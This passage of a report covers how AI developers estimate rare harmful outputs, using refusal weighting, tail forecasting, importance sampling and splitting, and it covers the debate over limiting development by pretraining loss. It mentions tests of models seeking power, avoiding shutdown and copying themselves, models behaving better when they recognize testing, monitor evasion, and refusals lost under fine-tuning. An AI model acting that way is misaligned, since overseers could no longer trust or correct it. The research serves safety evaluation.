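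On a news classification task with no harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning raised HarmBench failures only slightly, from 7.0% to 8.0%. The added term lowered them to 6.0% but reduced accuracy on the task from 90.9% to 88.6%.

### More weight or more examples

Sampling a group ten times as often has the same average effect on training as giving it ten times the weight, but the steps are steadier because the group's influence is spread over more batches. For example, if a batch of 500 contains no rare case 61% of the time, a weight of 100 leaves most steps unchanged and pulls the others sharply towards one or two examples.

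Neither method adds information. If a developer gives 56 examples a weight of 20, they count as much as 1,120 examples, but the model still trains on only 56 different ones and can memorize them. With 1,120 independent examples, the random error in the group's average loss would be about 4.5 times smaller, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. New examples also cover requests that the old ones miss. If the data contains no refusals about nerve agents, for example, neither method can add them.

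More examples don't always help, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo was no safer after fine-tuning with 1,000 refusals mixed in than with 250, and replay worked nearly as well with 50 stored examples as with 250. A model that has already learned to refuse may need only a few varied examples, with their own weight in the loss, to keep doing so. A model that has never learned to recognize a kind of dangerous request needs new examples of it, and probably similar but harmless requests too, so that it doesn't learn to refuse those.

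## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Extra weight on refusals can make dangerous answers rarer, but a developer still has to find out how rare they are. The obvious method, sending the model many prompts and counting the failures, works badly if failures occur much less than once in that many prompts.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, at random. The chance of seeing at least one in n independent tests is

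1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the probability of failure per query. With 10,000 tests the chance is about 1%, so the developer will almost surely see no failures. Yet 100 million queries from users should produce about 100.

Ten thousand tests without a failure rule out high failure rates. If the failure rate were 3/n, the chance of no failures in n tests would be about e⁻³, or 5%, so 3/n is an upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests the bound is 0.03%, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million queries. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure.

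Asking each question only once also misses failures that appear in only some of a model's sampled answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. An automated judge labeled the answers, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would produce about one false alarm per request.

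### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, a group based mostly at Anthropic, forecast failures at a larger scale than they test. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior. This probability can be measured even when it is far smaller than one divided by the number of tests. For instance, if the harmful answer is a fixed sentence, multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens gives the answer's probability without sampling.

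They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Higher probabilities give higher scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. Under one of these, the Gumbel, ln S is close to a straight line for high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

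where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q)). The paper's printed version has the wrong sign on b.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and a straight-line forecast assumes it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts. This gives a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or one in 32,000, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and about one in 2,400 for the riskiest in 100,000. Small measurement errors grow as the forecast extends to more prompts. If the second probability had been 10⁻⁵·⁵, about three times higher, the last forecast would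 be six times higher.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one prompt elicits the behavior can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting it, the probability is 63%.

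### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and misaligned actions. To test misuse, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular piece of harmful information. To test misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

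Each forecast used at most 1,000 prompts, and most were checked against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Line through the tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
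| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: riskiest prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest misuse prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the bell curve did so 72% of the time, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

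The error for the riskiest misaligned action is tiny partly because the probabilities are high, which leaves little room for error on this scale. When no test prompt had pushed the probability past 50%, so that a forecast was needed, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve.

Most of the misuse tests used one fixed sentence or keyword, but a model can reveal the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt and looking for a keyword anywhere in them. The error for the riskiest prompt was 0.17, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the riskiest prompt in use would be no worse than the riskiest in the test set.

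The forecasts are reliable only if users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not be true of people who adapt their attacks to the model. The test set must also reach far enough into the tail for the curves to be straight, and some of the curves in the Haiku test were not. A failure with a separate cause, such as a trigger phrase that occurs in one prompt in 50,000, would probably not affect the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts.

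The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, whereas popular chatbots receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they couldn't test it there.

### Sampling where failures are common

Other researchers estimate a small probability directly. Importance sampling draws from a distribution Q in which failures are common, then corrects for the change:

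p = average of F(x) · P(x)/Q(x), over samples x from Q

If samples come from a distribution that makes each failure 10,000 times as likely as it is under the original distribution, each sampled failure counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. A hundred failures in 1,000 samples then give an estimated failure rate of 0.00001 under the original distribution.

Angell and colleagues get Q by shifting the model's internal activity away from the refusal direction, which makes it comply more often. To keep Q close to the original, they can mix the two models' predictions or return to the original model after the first few tokens. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, where direct sampling would usually find no failures. The method also worked for invented facts and flattering agreement with the user, so it could apply to honesty as well as refusals.

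Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study models that have one to four layers and always output the most probable token. They estimate how often random text of a given kind, such as jumbled Python code, makes the model output one particular token. Two of their methods use importance sampling, and use gradients to find which input tokens make that output more likely.

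They also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding any failing inputs. They ran the model on 65,536 random inputs and split its final activations for each into a part along the direction in which the smallest change would produce the target token, and the remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true.

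For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton score the error as

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

On the four-layer model, the better importance sampling method had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for activation extrapolation and 2.62 for the best constant guess. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.62 to an estimate 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high. These scores include a correction fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have.

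Activation extrapolation could still be useful when a search finds no failing input, because importance sampling then estimates the failure probability as zero. Wu and Hilton also suggest training a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the failures found, but extrapolation could provide a training signal before anyone has found a failure.

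### Splitting a rare event into common steps

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses multilevel splitting on the same small models. The method starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It discards the lowest-scoring ones, copies the rest and moves the copies at random without letting any score fall below the current level. Then it raises the level and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each of six levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

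They also propose a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates:

loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and a weight of p^(α−2) makes the loss for a given relative error about the same however rare the failure is. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low or too high gives a loss of about 2.96. With α = 2, which is Wu and Hilton's loss apart from ε, an estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.70 and one ten times too high gives 1.40.

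The best-performing method depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it beat splitting at α = 2. A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer that bias, but one with little time to investigate false alarms may not.

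Splitting can also be done while the model is writing an answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause many partial answers at intervals and group them by the model's internal state or by a harm score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look dangerous and together carry 1% of the probability. The method might copy those 10 until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00002, and cut the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. All the text still comes from the original model, and the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped.

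Grouping affects the noise in the estimate. For a toxic continuation of a children's story, the best grouping needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, while grouping by harm score alone needed more than twice as many. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single run's estimate was about 1.6 times the average estimate.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from statistical physics. They repeatedly cut a finished text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result using a rule that favors extreme values of some score. They then combine runs that favor extreme values to different degrees to recover the original probabilities. They test the method on a small story model by looking for text that is very hard to read.

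The table compares what the methods need and how their developers checked them.

| Method | Needs | Reach | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights, a judge | About 10⁻⁴, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples | 10,000 samples per prompt |
| Wu and Hilton | Gradients or activations | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, with 65,536 runs | 4.3 billion runs |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations and a statistical model of them | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | The same 4.3 billion runs |
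| Liu and colleagues | Internal states, a graded score | About 10⁻⁵, with up to half the samples | About 1 million samples |
| Dorman and colleagues | Sampled text, a graded score | Orders of magnitude rarer for equal tokens | 4.2 million direct samples, where they overlap |

The smallest estimates are the hardest to check. Angell and colleagues list one of 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 samples are far too few to confirm an estimate that small. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion runs contain only about four failures, so the reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%. The methods that produce such small estimates have also been tested only on very small models, with a single output token and mostly meaningless input.

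### Naming the failure and choosing the prompts

All these estimates require someone to define the failure first, whether as a token, a sentence, a score or a judge's verdict. They therefore don't cover failures that nobody has thought of, which is a serious limitation for a developer worried about unexpected effects of compression.

A broad definition of failure helps somewhat. Wu and Hilton point out that failure could be defined by another model's answer to a general question, such as whether a program contains bugs. A search can also turn up problems its designers didn't specify. Dorman and colleagues were looking for unreadable stories and found the model repeating "ru" dozens of times, in text it gave a high probability.

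Weighted ensemble sampling also lets a developer widen the definition of a failure after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxic text afterwards, which made the event more than six times as common. Reusing the old samples gave estimates that differed from the reference value by 1% to 14%. Two methods that had targeted the original definition, including Angell and colleagues' method, gave estimates about 60% too low.

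Test prompts that don't resemble real use are a separate problem. These methods help to estimate rₖ, the rate of bad answers to one kind of prompt in the earlier formula for expected harm, but fₖ, the share of prompts of that kind, depends on users. Suppose the model fails on one in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. If users send 100 million prompts and one in a million is of that kind, the expected number of failures is 0.1. If a jailbreak spreads online and the share rises to one in 1,000, the expected number rises to 100, although the model has not changed.

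Small changes in wording can also affect how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to bypass safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the riskiest paraphrase. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst risk in a held-out set of paraphrases well, but they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the held-out ones probably closely resembled some in the test set. The risk from entirely new requests would be harder to predict.

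Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. They use a separate model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, so that every model they test faces the same distribution of prompts, and then apply multilevel splitting. The method requires only the models' answers, and in some cases it took as few as 200 queries. The estimated probabilities change with the model that generates the prompts, and the researchers do not claim that these prompts resemble real use. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models.

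### Before and after compression or retraining

Test prompts don't need to be as realistic for comparing two versions of a model as for forecasting real failures, because both versions can be tested on the same prompts. The comparison can also reveal changes too small for an ordinary refusal test to detect.

Suppose quantization raises the chance that a model complies with a certain kind of harmful request from one in a million to one in 1,000. If the first token determines whether the model complies, the loss on that token rises by only 0.001 nats, too little to show up in the mean or a percentile of the loss. A test that samples one answer to each of 220 requests would find no compliance about 80% of the time. Kadadekar's audit of quantized models apparently used that many requests. If users send 100,000 such requests, the expected number of harmful answers rises from 0.1 to 100. Estimating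 the probability of compliance for each request could reveal the change before users encounter it.

Comparisons between models suggest that this is a practical concern. On the requests Angell and colleagues used, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B looked equally safe when each gave its most probable answer. After 10,000 samples per request, however, Qwen had given at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of the requests, about 10 percentage points below Llama's share.

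Smaller changes are harder to detect. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models would write the riskiest prompt for a given budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. With weighted ensemble sampling, one run per version could not reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate. Averaging 40 runs of the story experiment would reduce the standard deviation to about a quarter of the estimate, but it would take more than half a million samples.

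The judge's accuracy also needs to be checked on both versions, because it may count a compressed model's failed attempts to comply as harmful answers. When failures are very rare, even a slight change in the judge's false-positive rate could exceed the real difference between the versions.

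## OpenAI's proposal to set development limits by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use an average loss to decide when to slow down. Each company would measure how well its models predict a body of text and promise not to go below a certain loss until researchers can understand and monitor such models better. The loss would measure what models can do, while other tests would check whether they refuse dangerous requests or admit ignorance.

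### Loss as a measure of capability

Pachocki believes that new and surprising capabilities come mainly from better compression, and that most other methods only harness what it produces. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because an ideal code uses −log₂ q bits for a token to which the model gave probability q. The average loss in bits is therefore the average length of a compressed token. At a loss of 0.99 nats per token, 10,000 tokens compress to about 14,300 bits, and at 0.76 nats they compress to about 11,000.

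OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

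Cotra and colleagues, writing for the evaluator METR, estimated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't claim to know which ones. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732. At the recent rate, its successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, but this forecast is weakly supported because it relies on only a few months of data.

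Loss has advantages for this purpose. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, it may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

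Perplexity also compares well with computing power, which some laws use to decide which models to regulate. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

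### The limits and their admitted weaknesses

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's post, which calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross these limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's methods of auditing models to work less well as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognize that they are being tested. He also wants companies to agree on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the arguments for their safety by the time anyone first uses the models.

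The proposal still lacks detail. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't name a value for the first limit.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between companies, are detached from evaluations that anyone could act on, don't account for advances outside pretraining, and have an unknown floor.

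Equal reductions in loss may represent very different amounts of progress, depending on the floor, the part of the loss that comes from unpredictability no model can remove. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 nats eliminates more than a third of the reducible error if the floor is 0.60 nats, but only about an eighth if it is 0.30.

### Anthropic's numbers

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's model losses and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit: it does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it could push them towards riskier training.

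The losses of Anthropic's models run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the company's strongest internal model. A naive comparison would put Claude 1, from March 2023, far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761.

The numbers aren't comparable, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 600 nats on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 600 tokens and the other into 900, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.67, although they predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average.

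Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for differences in tokenization. But Claude 1's loss is less than a third of GPT-3.5's, and tokenization alone probably can't explain such a large gap. The test texts presumably differ too, and a fair comparison would need to use the same text for each model. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble one fairly easily.

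### Equal losses, unequal models

The table compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports the figures from Kaplan's post. Losses are comparable only within a company. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public.

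| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

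GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because reinforcement learning taught it to reason at length before answering. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable and scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining.

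When the difference in loss is large, lower loss does go with higher capability. Both companies' best models have much lower losses than their 2024 models. But post-training also improved over those years, so the long-term trend overstates how well loss predicts capability. Among models with similar losses, the one with the higher loss can even be more capable, as is the case with Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's internal August model.

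### How much a limit could slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated on November 30 how much models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss in a way that doesn't depend on how it divides text into tokens, then fitted

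ECI = a + b · loss + c · release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained overall. If the same ratio holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so directly, and it could be wrong in either direction. Companies that could not lower their loss would put more effort into other ways of improving their models, so capability at a fixed loss might rise faster than it has. The step from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points, which is about three years of progress at Ivanov's rate if the two versions of the index have similar scales. But some of the gains in open-weight models may come from training on the outputs of stronger closed models, and those gains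 would shrink if the closed models stopped improving.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that newer models may do better on OpenAI's test partly because they train on more code. Ivanov's data weaken this objection to OpenAI's curve, because his result was nearly the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a miscellaneous mixture. But they don't rule it out for OpenAI's own models.

A limit could also lead companies to accumulate unused improvements. Larsen and colleagues warn that better training algorithms discovered under the limit could leak to others, or allow very fast growth once a company abandons the limit. They still favor the proposal, because even a temporary delay provides more time and companies could amend the standard later.

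### Raising the loss on purpose

A company can make its model's loss look worse without making the model much less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

In a milder version, suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model's loss on each of these tokens is 20 nats higher than it otherwise would be. Its average loss rises by 0.1 nats, enough to undo most of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The lost refusal in the earlier example raised the average by only 0.000015 nats.

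An auditor would probably notice a missing letter. Kaplan is more concerned about ordinary technical choices, such as how the learning rate declines at the end of training, whether the developer adds other objectives to the loss, and whether the test text has an unfamiliar format. These can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by letting it rise. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results.

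Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They admit it may be unclear what counts as manipulation, for instance when a company switches to an objective that predicts several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it.

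### The push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third drawback concerns safety more directly. Companies that reach a limit on pretraining could apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he argues that intensive training can amplify bad behavior because of a single flaw in how one of them rewards the model.

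As evidence, he published misalignment scores, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four models that went through later training at the same time. Haiku 5.5, with the weakest base model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, with the strongest base model, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better.

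Some evidence also supports Pachocki. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve along with the models they monitor. On balance, he considers it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted, but four audit scores are not enough to settle the matter.

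### Refusals and honesty under a loss limit

Developers compute pretraining loss before they teach a model most of its refusals and honesty caveats. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". If a company trains two chatbots from one base model, and one refuses every request for help with a weapon while the other complies, both have the same pretraining loss.

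Here a lost refusal adds nothing to the average, whereas each error diluted in the theorem on perplexity adds a little. A larger test set, a percentile or a heavier weight on rare cases would therefore not help. OpenAI's codebase would be unsuitable as test text in any case, since it presumably contains few requests that a model should refuse. Safety text in pretraining is a partial exception to the timing, because it can make later refusals last longer, but a test on code would barely detect this effect.

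The push towards reinforcement learning could make this omission more harmful. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic weakened refusals in the small models that Lu and colleagues trained. A company could similarly weaken refusals in a much larger model while staying exactly at the agreed limit.

None of this refutes Pachocki's proposal, which uses loss to estimate how capable a model is. Under the proposal, a lower loss would call for more evidence of good behavior, and he asks for separate progress in monitoring before developers go further. Average loss reflects general ability fairly well because general ability affects predictions throughout a text, but it reflects narrow abilities less well. Skill at modifying a pathogen, for instance, might contribute almost nothing to the loss on a company's code, so tests for particular dangers would still be necessary at any loss.

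It is reasonable to use the average loss to trigger closer examination of a model. If it does so too early, the company loses some time. But we can't infer that a model is safe because its loss is above the limit, or that a new version behaves like the old one because the loss is unchanged. In the table, for example, o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o and was far more capable.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and companies would wait some days before using a new model for research on AI capabilities. Developers could also test refusals and honesty during that wait. They would need to repeat these tests for every finished model, because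 the base model's loss is the same for every chatbot trained from it.
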